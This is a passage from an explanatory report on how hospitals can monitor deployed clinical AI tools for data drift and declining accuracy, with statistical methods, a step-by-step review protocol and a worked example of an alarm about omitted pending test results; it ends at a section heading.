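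| Performance loss | The tool is wrong more often, by more than a set margin | Any of the above, or a change to the product |

Inputs can change a great deal without worsening a model's performance. From March 2020, COVID-19 changed the chest X-rays at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied a classifier for 14 conditions, using 239,235 X-rays from before and after the disease emerged. A statistical test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected the change, with some delay, but the classifier's AUROC (the chance that it scores a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it) hardly changed. An average over 14 conditions can hide a decline in one of them, and in another experiment the scores for single conditions changed more than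 the averages did.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case at Clalit Health Services in Israel, which monitors the inputs to a model that predicts hospital admissions. In mid-2023 the monitoring system detected a shift in the results of one blood test, and staff traced it to a new test kit. Researchers reran the model and found that after 18 months the shift would have changed the predicted risk by more than one percentage point for only about 1% of patients.

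It is hard to predict which changes will affect a model's performance. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals. The researchers found no shift in the data after two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which helps diagnose heart attacks. But when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

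Performance can also fall while the inputs look the same. A model at Mount Sinai in New York, also described in *A global log for medical AI*, predicts missed appointments from 22 facts about the appointment and the patient's history. A snowstorm can keep patients at home without changing any of those facts. Or suppose a hospital's infection specialists stop recommending an antibiotic because local bacteria have become resistant, but a generative tool still recommends it. Patients describe their bladder infections as they did last month and the tool gives the same advice, so a test that only compares inputs and outputs with last month's won't detect that the advice is now wrong.

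Label shift, a change in how common a condition is, can make a tool's alarms less trustworthy even if it still tells sick patients from healthy ones as well as before. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* followed a chest X-ray tool at 12 US hospitals. COVID-19 was present in 20.4% of its sample from November 2020 and 4.8% of its sample from early 2021, though the researchers selected the two samples differently. A tool that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients would be right in 67% of its alarms if 20.4% of patients had COVID-19, but in only 29% if 4.8% did.

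### What carries over to free text

Conventional models, such as a sepsis score, tend to decline because patients gradually come to differ from those the model was trained on. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) cites studies suggesting that over 90% of AI models can lose performance over time. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that we can't assume this decline in a language model, because its developer did not train it for one task in one population. They still expect its behavior to vary across populations in ways that are hard to predict. They attribute changes in its performance to prompts, outdated knowledge and the setting in which people use it.

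If they are right, a shift in inputs is weaker evidence of a problem in a note-writing tool than in a sepsis score, and reviewing the outputs matters more. Input monitoring still takes little effort. A hospital can track the language, length and topic of messages. It can also convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare this month's embeddings with last year's.

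A discharge summary has no single correct *y*, so a reviewer has to judge whether the output passes or fails on each risk dimension. The hospital then measures performance loss as a rise in the share of failures. Dolin and colleagues use a similar right-or-wrong indicator, but only for predictive models. They exclude generative AI and say that their framework does not yet cover hallucinations, changes to prompts or outputs that vary from run to run. However, the pass-fail arithmetic is the same for AI that reads scans and AI that writes clinical notes, so most of it should still apply wherever someone can judge the outputs reliably.

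Kellogg and colleagues would also pool results across tools that use the same model for similar work. In their example, a hospital uses one model for hospital-course summaries, visit notes and discharge instructions. Reviewers find a few omissions in each, too few to reveal a pattern in any one tool. When they pool the results, they find that the omissions happen when the input is too long, and the hospital can fix all three tools by shortening it.

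Pooling results from several tools can make a shared decline easier to detect. Suppose a hospital has three tools that each normally fail 2% of the time, and reviewers find 4 failures in 100 outputs from each. If a tool's failure rate hasn't changed, a result at least that bad has a 14% chance of occurring. For the pooled 12 failures in 300, the chance is about 2%. If only one tool has deteriorated, pooling can make the decline harder to detect, because the other two tools bring down the combined failure rate.

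### Testing the data and the performance separately

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals mostly check performance by hand, sporadically, and with averages that hide declines in particular groups. They want formal tests with known error rates, and they want one test for changed data and another for worse performance. Each starts from a null hypothesis, which the hospital keeps unless the evidence against it is strong:

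- **Data:** the cases before and after come from the same distribution.
- **Performance:** *M*(before) − *M*(after) ≤ *τ*, where *M* is a score such as the share of outputs without a serious error, and *τ* is the largest drop that the hospital will tolerate.

They also describe a performance test against a fixed floor, which can give a different result. In the earlier sepsis example, the chatbot's miss rate rose from 2% to 4%, so the share of cases it caught fell from 98% to 96%. That is still above the 95% floor on its label, but the two-point drop would be too large for a hospital that set *τ* at one percentage point.

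The case for testing inputs and performance separately is strong. A test of the inputs needs no verdicts from clinicians, so a computer can run it every night on every case. But as the X-ray and antibiotic examples show, it can raise false alarms and miss real problems. Only the performance test measures harm, and it needs clinicians' verdicts, which are slow and expensive to get.

Dolin and colleagues therefore want both tests to use few labelled cases. One approach is to have clinicians judge the most informative cases, such as those where the model is least certain. But a language model can be confidently wrong, so a hospital that reviews only uncertain cases would miss the model's worst errors. Another approach is to use a stand-in outcome that arrives sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, though the link between the stand-in and the real outcome can itself drift.

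In their scheme, a hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests performance and then looks for the patient groups affected. Waiting for the inputs to shift would be unwise with generative tools, because a supplier can replace the model overnight while patients keep asking the same questions.

### Do real hospital data break the assumptions?

The main objection to these tests is that they treat the cases within each period as independent draws from one stable distribution, when hospital data are neither independent nor stable. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, argues that patients, diseases and clinical practice keep changing, and that AI adds to this by altering what clinicians do. Chakraborty simulates a model that would have passed a single test at launch. Over 12 months, its AUROC stays near 0.83 while its calibration error, the gap between predicted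 and actual risk, rises from 0.02 to 0.12.

Independence is often the worse problem. An intensive care system in Bern, another case in *A global log for medical AI*, recalculates each patient's risk every five minutes, and produced 223,840 records from 212 admissions. Anyone who treated those records as independent would be absurdly confident in the results. Notes by the same doctor also resemble each other. If a hospital reviews *m* notes from each doctor and the correlation between them is *r*, the usual approximation is:

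effective sample = number of notes / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With ten notes from each of 40 doctors and a correlation of 0.05, 400 notes are worth about 276.

The hospital can create much of the randomness it needs by drawing its sample at random from all of a month's outputs. It can then estimate that month's error rate with a known margin of error. Because the margin comes from the random draw, it holds however the errors cluster, and the patients do not have to be independent. The estimate applies only to that month, so the hospital has to draw a new sample for the next one.

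Analysts can handle some of the remaining problems directly. The researchers in Bern calculated their margins of error by resampling whole patients instead of single records. A hospital can compare January with the previous January to allow for flu. Chakraborty's simulation is a good argument for repeated testing and for measuring calibration. Chakraborty would sound an alarm when calibration error passes a preset limit, but someone still has to test whether a measured breach is real or due to chance. Dolin and colleagues concede that they have not yet extended their framework to data with patterns over time.

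### How many outputs to review

A system can make many serious errors even if a sample of its outputs contains none. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in 300 random outputs is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this bound. At 50,000 conversations a month, a chatbot with a 1% error rate would make 500 serious errors.

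Detecting a change takes more. Suppose the error rate at release was 2%, and the hospital wants to know if it has reached 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise. The standard formula is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]²

This gives about 390 outputs. The hospital would expect about 8 errors if the error rate had not changed and about 16 if it had doubled. It would sound the alarm at 13 errors.

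| Change to detect | Outputs to review |
|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 390 |
| 2% to 3% | 1,400 |
| 0.2% to 0.4% | 4,000 |

These figures apply only if the hospital knows the starting rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample too, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 900 outputs from before the rise and 900 from after. That is a good reason to review many outputs when a tool is new.

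Data tests need large samples as well. Kore and colleagues used the X-rays and the classifier's outputs to try to detect a rise in the share of male patients. They could detect an increase of 40% with 4,000 images, but with 500 they could not detect even the largest increase they tried. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays.

### False alarms add up

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. A hospital that runs one such test a month has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. If it tests ten independent risk dimensions each month, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% every month. The real monthly chance is probably somewhat lower, because one bad note often fails on several dimensions, so they aren't fully independent. But staff who often investigate false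 alarms are likely to stop investigating.

The simplest remedy is to make each test stricter. Dividing 5% by 12 gives a significance level of about 0.4% for each monthly test, which keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%. The stricter test needs about 710 outputs a month instead of 390 for the same chance of catching a doubling. With many dimensions and patient groups, the required sample becomes impractically large. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that instead limit the expected share of alarms that are false.

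### Control charts, running totals and sequential tests

**A control chart** is a plot of the monthly error rate with a limit drawn on it. To make one, the hospital:

1. measures the normal rate over a stable period, say 2%;
2. calculates how much a monthly sample varies by chance, which for 400 outputs is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 400), or 0.7 percentage points;
3. sets the limit three times that far above the normal rate, at 4.1%;
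4. investigates any month above the limit, which here means 17 or more errors.

The chance of a false alarm is then about 4% a year. But if the true rate doubles to 4%, the chart has only a little over a 40% chance of detecting the increase in any given month, because it uses that month's data alone.

**A cumulative sum chart**, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of excess errors. Each month, the hospital adds that month's errors, subtracts the normal number plus an allowance, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. *A global log for medical AI* sets the allowance at half a standard deviation and the warning level at four standard deviations. In this example, the normal number is 8 and the standard deviation is 2.8, so the hospital subtracts 9.4 each month and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 11.2.

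| Month | Errors in 400 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 14 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 12 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 15 | 16.4 (alarm) |

No month reached 17, so the control chart would never have raised an alarm. The baseline is the weak point, because *A global log for medical AI* estimated it from only two time windows. If those were unusually good or bad, every later total would be off.

A CUSUM can also adjust for the mix of patients. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, did this for two commercial chest X-ray tools. They calculated how likely each tool was to report a finding for a patient of a given age and sex. To test whether the odds of a positive had doubled, they then added to the total for each positive output and subtracted for each negative one. A less expected positive adds more, so a finding with an expected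 probability of 10% adds 0.60 and one with 50% adds 0.29. They set each alarm limit by simulating 5,000 series in which nothing had changed and choosing the limit that about 5% of them crossed. They did this separately for each finding, so a tool that reports many findings will still produce some false alarms.

**A sequential test** lets the hospital look at the results as often as it likes. For example, to detect a rise in the serious error rate from 2% to 4%, the hospital starts with a score of 1, doubles it whenever a reviewer finds a serious error, and multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 whenever an output passes. It sounds the alarm if the score reaches 20. If the error rate stays at 2% or below, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if someone checks after every output for years. If the rate is 4% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 400 outputs on average.

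This test is slower to detect a decline that begins after a long period of normal performance. After 1,000 outputs at the normal rate, the score has typically fallen to about 0.002, and if the tool then gets worse, the score takes about 800 extra outputs to recover. A CUSUM avoids this delay because it never falls below zero, but it will give a false alarm if it runs long enough. A hospital could restart the sequential test each quarter and raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 80, which keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5%.

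### Getting more from each clinician's review

Random sampling wastes reviews on easy cases. Suppose a tool writes 10,000 discharge summaries a month, and 1,000 of them are for patients on anticoagulants, for whom mistakes are most dangerous. A random sample of 400 would include only about 40 of those summaries. In stratified sampling, the hospital divides the outputs into groups and samples each one separately, so it could review 200 summaries for patients on anticoagulants and 200 for other patients.

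Suppose the hospital finds 12 errors among the 200 anticoagulant patients (6%) and 2 among the 200 others (1%). The sample deliberately over-represents the higher-risk anticoagulant group, so the hospital has to weight each group's error rate by its true share of patients: 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.5%. Without weighting, the overall rate would appear to be 14 in 400, or 3.5%. Kore and colleagues warn that drift can undermine a sampling plan, so the hospital should update the patient shares each month.

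An AI grader can extend a small human sample. Suppose the grader scores all 10,000 summaries and flags 8% as having errors. Clinicians read a random 400 of those summaries and find errors in 4%, while the grader flagged 8.5% of the same 400. The grader overcounted by 4.5 percentage points, so the hospital subtracts that from 8% and estimates an error rate of 3.5%. Unlike the previous section's correction for grader error, this one uses clinicians' verdicts from the same month, so it still works if the grader's accuracy has changed.

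The grader helps only if it is accurate enough. With a true error rate of 4%, 400 clinician reviews alone give a margin of about ±1.9 percentage points. Adding a grader that catches 80% of errors and passes 95% of correct notes widens the margin to about ±2.4 points, because its false alarms add noise. A grader that catches 90% and passes 99.5% narrows it to ±1.0, about the same as 1,500 clinician reviews alone. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines machine and human labels in a similar way and stays valid when results are checked repeatedly.

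### What monitoring has caught so far

Aidoc's *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring* summarises a study of a commercial device that checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The researchers used a language model to interpret radiologists' reports on 11,999 scans from April 2023 to June 2024, then compared the results with the device's output. The two disagreed on 373 scans (3.1%), which radiologists then reviewed. The researchers defined drift as a disagreement rate that stayed above a 95% confidence limit for seven days in a row, so a single unusual day could not set off an alarm.

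A fall of 2–3% in the device's specificity doubled or tripled the disagreements and was detectable in about three weeks. That is quick, because at roughly 26 scans a day such a fall adds only a few false positives a week. In 29 cases, the device had flagged a clot, the report had not, and the radiologist had not engaged with the device's result. The monitoring found four embolisms among these cases. Aidoc sells clinical AI, so it has an interest in showing that monitoring works.

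In this study, a language model monitored a conventional AI device that gave a yes-or-no output. Chart summaries have no independent report like the radiologist's to be compared with, so this method can't be expected to detect a similar decline in a summariser within three weeks.

The method depends on the language model reading reports correctly, which it seems to do well. *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection* reports that ChatGPT's accuracy was 0.995 in a test of a device that detects bleeding in the brain. It missed one case because the finding appeared outside the report's "Impression" section. However, disagreement with a radiologist does not prove that the device was wrong. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes a study of over 30,000 patients at Northwell. Radiologists and a pulmonary embolism tool disagreed in 2% of cases,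 and the tool was right in 23% of those.

Luis and colleagues tested their charts on past X-rays from two British hospital trusts. The tools' outputs were stable for most findings, and neither vendor updated its model during the study, so the charts have not yet been shown to detect a known fault. Over ten sessions in three months, readers' agreement with the AI stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. The researchers suspect automation bias, although the readers may also have learned when the AI was right. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, whose platform they tested. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the team extracted one trust's data too late, so they could report input and output monitoring only for the other trust.

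Studies of drift in generative tools are much scarcer. *A global log for medical AI* includes a three-month pilot at UC San Diego Health, where a version of Llama 3.1 answered questions about patients' records for a national measure of sepsis care. The model answered each question seven times, and the researchers calculated how often the answers matched, using 3,766 records from 48 patients. A hospital could track this match rate daily without clinicians judging the answers, and investigate if it fell suddenly, although matching answers can still be wrong.

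*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found little direct evidence on live monitoring of any clinical AI, and the strongest evidence came mostly from wealthy countries and radiology. Even in radiology, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* does not cover language-model tools. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of those hospitals had no continuous drift detection. Kellogg and colleagues say the field still has to work out how often to test language models and what thresholds to use. For now, a hospital has to set its alarm limits from its own early results.

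## A recurring test protocol for a hospital, step by step

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that drafts 3,000 discharge summaries a month, and a doctor edits and signs each one. The hospital can set up a ten-step protocol to detect when the drafts get worse and make sure someone acts. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any tool with similar error rates.

### Steps 1 to 3: list the tools, rank them and name an owner

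The hospital first lists every AI tool in use. Each entry gives the vendor, the product version, the foundation model and its version, the prompt version, the parts of the patient record the tool reads, who uses it, and the date of the last known change. The vendor will have to supply some of this information. If it won't name the model version, the hospital should record the version as unknown and test that tool more often.

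A hospital can easily leave tools off the list, because a clinician who saves a prompt has in effect made a new one. At Duke University's health system, clinicians can ask Scout, a program built on language models, questions about a patient's record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that users saved 752 prompts for reuse over 11 months and ran them 15,322 times. Only two of those prompts had completed approval for use across the health system. Duke gives each saved prompt an identifier and logs every run, so staff can find out who used a prompt that turns out to be faulty. The researchers think this tracking may matter more than restricting who can write prompts, because restrictions had pushed prompts into personal documents that nobody oversaw.

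The hospital then ranks its tools by risk, based on how much harm an error could do, whether anyone would notice in time, and how many patients the tool affects. The discharge tool ranks high on all three. If a summary omits a change to an anticoagulant, the patient could bleed. The family doctor who receives the summary can't easily check it against the hospital's record. A tool that drafts orders for office supplies can rank last.

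Duke ranks saved prompts mainly by how many people use them. A prompt with up to about five users needs a success rate above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance when tested on at least five patients' records. For 6 to 20 users, Duke requires at least 30 evaluated runs. These thresholds are practical choices that nobody has independently validated. Five records is very few, since a prompt that fails one time in five would still get all five right about a third of the time.

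*The owner* is the person who has to act when something goes wrong. In the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most institutions monitored their AI by ad hoc methods, and one informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), some organisations share responsibility for each tool among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist. This divides the work well, but after hours each of the three may assume that another will act. One of them, probably the clinical lead, should therefore have the authority to switch the tool off, as should a named deputy.

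### Steps 4 and 5: record a baseline and build a private test set

In the tool's first two months, clinicians compare 900 randomly chosen drafts with the patients' records. They find a serious error, one that could delay or change treatment, in 18 drafts (2%). Twelve of those drafts omit an important fact and six contain an unsupported statement. The clinicians also score the signed versions to learn how many of these errors the doctors removed.

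Even after 900 drafts, the true rate could be from about 1.2% to 3.1%. If it is 3%, a monthly alarm designed for 2% will go off about 40% of the time even when nothing has changed. The hospital should therefore refine its baseline as results come in, but only with data from months in which the product, the records and the patients stayed much the same. If it updates the baseline automatically, a slow decline will be absorbed into the baseline.

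The private test set consists of 200 past discharges, each with a list of the facts that clinicians say the summary must contain. The hospital deliberately chooses difficult cases, with changed doses, allergies, pending test results, or patients who needed an interpreter. It marks 20 of them as cases the tool must never fail. Stanford Health Care keeps similar sets for its own tasks. Timothy Keyes, a data scientist there, said in a 2025 conference talk that clinicians might read the notes of 100 patients and say whether they would refer each one to a specialist. Stanford runs these tests when a new model comes out or an old one is about to lose support. The data stay inside the hospital, so no model has been trained on the answers.

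Writing the test set takes longer than running it. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the testing of Hyperscribe, an AI scribe made by Canvas Medical, which employs several of the paper's authors. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing scoring rubrics, an average of 17.7 minutes each. At that pace, writing rubrics for 200 cases would take about 59 hours. Testing each new version of Hyperscribe cost about $3,600 in computing for some 8,000 notes, so running 200 cases five times would cost roughly $440.

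The hospital also needs a copy of the product that it can run on old records, and it may have to request this in the contract. Before relying on the test set, the hospital runs it ten times to see how much the score varies when nothing has changed. If the tool passes between 187 and 194 cases each time, the hospital can treat any score below 185 as unusual.

One failed case is weak evidence of a change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected that the supplier had changed its infrastructure without notice, but ordinary variation between runs could also have caused the failure. A hospital should rerun a failed case several times before calling the vendor.

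### Steps 6 to 8: sample live drafts, set limits and decide who acts

Each month the hospital draws 390 drafts at random from the 3,000, which gives it an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 2% to 4%. It gives clinicians about 90 to read each week rather than all 390 at the end of the month.

If clinicians find 13 or more drafts with a serious error in a month, the hospital investigates. If they find 17 or more, it restricts the tool immediately and investigates afterwards. If the error rate stays at 2%, the lower limit would give a false alarm about one month in 20, and the higher limit less than one month in 300. Reviewers record omissions and unsupported statements separately, but 390 drafts contain too few for a useful monthly limit, so the hospital checks those two counts each quarter, over 1,170 drafts.

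Published limits are little help. The UK medical device regulator's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report Final* describes the lack of clear methods for setting thresholds as an unresolved problem. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* gives one example, an alert when accuracy differs between patient groups by more than 10%. That would be far too loose for discharge summaries, because the alert would not trigger if 2% of English speakers' summaries and 11% of other patients' summaries had serious errors.

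Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework that Stanford Health Care uses. A monitoring plan there specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes, and what that person will do. The plan covers three areas: system integrity (whether the tool is running properly), performance (whether its output is accurate) and impact (whether it still benefits clinicians and patients). The discharge tool's plan could look like this:

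| Risk dimension | Metric | Data source | Frequency | Limit | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All serious errors | Drafts with at least one | 390 random drafts | Monthly | 13, then 17 | Clinical lead | Investigate at 13; restrict at 17 |
| Omissions | Drafts missing a fact that would change treatment | 1,170 random drafts | Quarterly | 24 | Clinical lead | Find which facts are missing |
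| Unsupported statements | Drafts with one that could change treatment | The same 1,170 | Quarterly | 13 | Clinical lead | Trace where they come from |
| Change in the product | Cases passed | 200 private cases | Weekly and after updates | Below 185, or two failures of a must-pass case | Data scientist | Rerun, then call the vendor |
| Unequal performance | Serious errors for patients who need an interpreter | 200 of their drafts | Quarterly | 9 | Quality lead | Restrict use for that group |
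| Over-reliance | Planted errors that doctors miss | Simulation with 40 errors | Twice a year | 9 | Head of training | Retrain staff or redesign the editing screen |
| Privacy | Another patient's details in a draft | Automatic check of every draft | Continuous | 1 | Privacy officer | Switch off until explained |
| Technical failure | Blank, late or failed drafts | System logs | Continuous | 5% in an hour | IT specialist | Move to the fallback |
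| Lost value | Drafts that doctors discard | Edit logs | Quarterly | 30% | Clinical lead | Consider withdrawing the tool |

The hospital should settle who may take each action before the first alarm:

- **Investigate.** The clinical lead starts within two working days, and the tool stays on.
- **Restrict.** The clinical lead stops the tool for some patients, or for one part of the summary such as the medicines list.
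- **Roll back.** The IT specialist and the vendor restore the previous version, then rerun the test set on it. This works only while the supplier still offers the old model, and only if the new version caused the problem.
- **Switch off.** The clinical lead or deputy can do this at any hour without waiting for a committee.

Switching the tool off is harder once doctors depend on it. If the hospital discharges about 100 patients a day and the tool saves ten minutes on each summary, switching it off adds about 17 hours of doctors' work a day. The hospital should therefore practise the switch-off on one ward first. If an AI grader also blocks unsafe drafts, its replacement needs the same care. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that disabling such a grader may remove a safeguard, and recommends checking the fallback before release.

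### Three clocks

The protocol has three schedules, which the hospital should keep separate. The hospital should respond to a serious incident without waiting for the monthly meeting, and should still review the random sample in months with many incidents. The monthly error rate should exclude drafts that clinicians read because of a complaint, since those are more likely than average to be wrong.

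**Continuous technical checks**, part of what Stanford calls system integrity, cover what a computer can detect on its own, such as failed drafts, slow responses, empty fields in the record and a change in the model's version name. They can miss clinical errors such as an omitted allergy.

**Scheduled tests** include the weekly test set, the monthly sample and the quarterly comparison of patient groups. According to a summary by Luis and colleagues, the Mayo Clinic also runs daily, weekly and annual checks on use, failures, data drift and users' feedback. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the clinic's radiology team has put 17 of its own algorithms into practice since 2019.

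The hospital runs **triggered tests** when the vendor changes the model or prompt, a new patient group starts using the tool, the hospital's record system changes, or someone reports a serious error. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. For the discharge tool, that might mean the 200 private cases plus 50 recent discharges. A new patient group needs its own baseline. If the children's ward adopts the tool, clinicians should read its first few hundred drafts there before relying on results from adults.

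Triggers depend on people telling the owner what has happened. The owner should receive the vendor's update notices and the IT department's calendar of planned changes. Existing patient-safety systems have difficulty detecting the risks of AI, according to Duke University's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026), so staff also need a quick way to report errors, such as a short form in the software. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a form that asks whether the clinician agrees with the AI, what the right answer is, why the case is uncertain, whether the image is poor, and what the clinician did next.

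### Steps 9 and 10: log each decision and retire old tests

The log records each signal, the versions in use, who decided what, and why. It should include decisions to do nothing, because three harmless-looking signals in a row may have the same cause. The hospital also needs to keep the drafts and the text the tool read long enough to investigate problems that surface months later. The British study lost one site's data after 30 days, and Luis and colleagues now recommend setting retention periods in advance.

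Once a year, the data scientist looks for test cases that every version of the tool has passed. These no longer help distinguish good versions from bad ones, so the hospital replaces most of them with recent failures. It should keep the 20 must-pass cases even if the tool has never failed them, because their purpose is to catch a rare disaster. Before switching, the hospital runs the same version of the tool on both the old and new sets to keep scores comparable. If that version passes 191 old cases and 178 new ones, the drop of 13 comes from the harder test.

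### An alarm about missing test results

On 2 November the clinical lead adds up October's reviews and finds 15 drafts with serious errors, above the limit of 13. A second clinician scores the same drafts without seeing the first verdicts and confirms serious errors in 14. The reviewers and the rubric haven't changed since September, so stricter scoring doesn't explain the rise.

Nine of the drafts omit a test result that was still pending when the patient left. All nine tests went to an outside laboratory, and all nine patients went home after 6 October. The tool has passed at least 190 of the 200 private cases every week, and the vendor says it has changed nothing, which suggests that the problem is in the records. The IT specialist finds that on 6 October the hospital moved outside laboratory orders to a new field, which the tool doesn't read. The private cases all use the old field, so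 they could not have revealed the problem.

The clinical lead restricts the tool that afternoon, so that doctors write the summary themselves for any patient with an outside test pending. Rolling the tool back would not help, because it has not changed. Switching it off would stop 3,000 drafts a month to prevent about 70 faulty ones.

The hospital then has to find the patients already affected. It searches the laboratory's records and the saved drafts and finds 74 drafts with a missing test. Doctors had added the test by hand in 31 of them, so 43 patients went home with an incomplete summary. Staff contact these patients' family doctors, and two patients turn out to have infections that need antibiotics.

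The vendor connects the new field a week later. The hospital tests the repair on 60 recent records, lifts the restriction, and has clinicians read the next 100 drafts for patients with outside tests. It also adds ten cases in the new format to its private set. From then on, IT must tell the owner before changing any field the tool reads, and three similar serious errors in one week will start an investigation without waiting for the monthly total. The monthly sample took 27 days to reveal this problem, which a triggered test on 6 October would have found the same day.

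### The cost of review, and what a small hospital could give up

Reading 390 drafts at ten minutes each takes 65 clinician hours a month, or 780 a year, nearly half of one full-time job. Shah and colleagues estimate that a clinician's rubric costs about $29.50, or $100 an hour. At that rate, the monthly review would cost about $6,500. Some hospitals would pay more. Keyes, when asked about the hourly cost of having clinicians label data, replied that "whatever number you're thinking of, it's too low". Ten minutes is also optimistic for a patient with a long stay.

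The review time is reasonable for this hospital. If the tool saves ten minutes on each of 3,000 summaries a month, it saves 500 hours, and the review takes 13% of that. A hospital that writes 300 summaries a month saves 50 hours. It would need more than five weeks to produce 390 drafts, and reading them all would take longer than the tool saves in a month.

A smaller hospital therefore has to drop, share or automate some of the work.

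| Change | Clinician hours saved | What the hospital would then fail to see |
|---|---|---|
| Drop: read 100 drafts a month instead of 390 | 48 a month | Most doublings of the error rate, since the alarm would catch one in only about 37% of months |
| Drop: skip the simulations of over-reliance | A few each year | Doctors who sign drafts without reading them |
| Share: ten hospitals with the same product read 39 drafts each | 58 a month | Faults in one hospital's own templates or records |
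| Share: rely on the vendor's test set | 59 once | The effect of local settings, and anything the vendor chose not to test |
| Automate: an AI grader scores every draft, and clinicians read 50 that it flags and 50 that it passes | 48 a month | Many of the errors that the grader also misses |

Sharing is probably the best trade-off, provided the hospitals use the same version and the same rubric. It would have missed the laboratory problem, though, since nine of the ten hospitals would have had no such errors. Keyes describes another way to save time, which is to collect judgements clinicians already make. At Stanford, a language model suggests which patients might benefit from seeing a specialist and cites its evidence. Clinicians agree or disagree with the suggestions, and the team tracks how often they disagree. This takes almost no extra time, but it can't detect errors that clinicians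 accept.

A few parts of the protocol take so little effort that there is no good reason to drop them: the list of tools, the named owner, the error-reporting form and the right to switch a tool off. A hospital starting from nothing could begin with those and a short list of measures. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) did something like this with its AI scribe. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes a quick process in which staff agreed on a feasible first set of measures for immediate priorities such as safety, equity and workflow. Many hospitals have not got that far. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 47.4% of US hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment.

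### Stale tests, tired reviewers and unread dashboards

Fixed tests become outdated, if only because doctors change how they write notes. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to solve this by having a language model write new questions and answers from patients' notes at Stanford. Physicians checked the first 675. The researchers then repeated the process on admissions from two years later, without more checking, and the new test was about as hard as the old one.

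This could save a hospital many hours, but the generated answers contain mistakes. Physicians judged 92.0% of the first batch consistent with the chart and 89.8% complete. That is good enough for comparing two versions of a tool, since both are tested against the same faulty answers, but not for must-pass cases, which clinicians should still write or check.

Even a fresh test set is not enough on its own. *Lessons from deploying the ChatEHR system at Stanford Medicine* concludes that benchmarks are insufficient for monitoring a system in which clinicians decide what to ask. A fixed test set suits the discharge tool better than it would suit a chatbot, because the tool does the same task every time, but both still need to be tested on samples from live use.

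Reviewers' fatigue may do more damage than stale tests because it can hide a real decline in the AI's accuracy. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of serious errors in January but only 60% by June, while the true error rate rises from 2% to 3%. They will report an error rate of 1.8% both times. The hospital can detect this by slipping ten drafts with known errors into each month's reviews and counting how many the reviewers catch, while leaving those drafts out of the reported error rate. Short sessions and paid time would also help, since a doctor who reads 30 summaries after a night shift is unlikely to read the last ten well. Some cases are also harder to review. Shah and colleagues' clinicians took between 5 and 30 minutes per case, and spent longest on long mental health conversations and complicated cancer treatment.

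Unread dashboards are partly a design problem. Vanderbilt University's *Human centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes a dashboard designed around its users, with expandable summaries and a separate page for each model. Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Proactive AI monitoring in radiology* reports that radiologists helped design the dashboard there. But even a good dashboard depends on someone opening it, so it is safer to send each alarm to the owner, require a reply within one working day, and pass the alarm to the deputy if none comes. At the monthly meeting, the owner should have to choose whether to continue, restrict or stop each high-risk tool. The hospital can also send a test alarm twice a year to see whether anyone answers.

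### What hospitals have found by testing and monitoring

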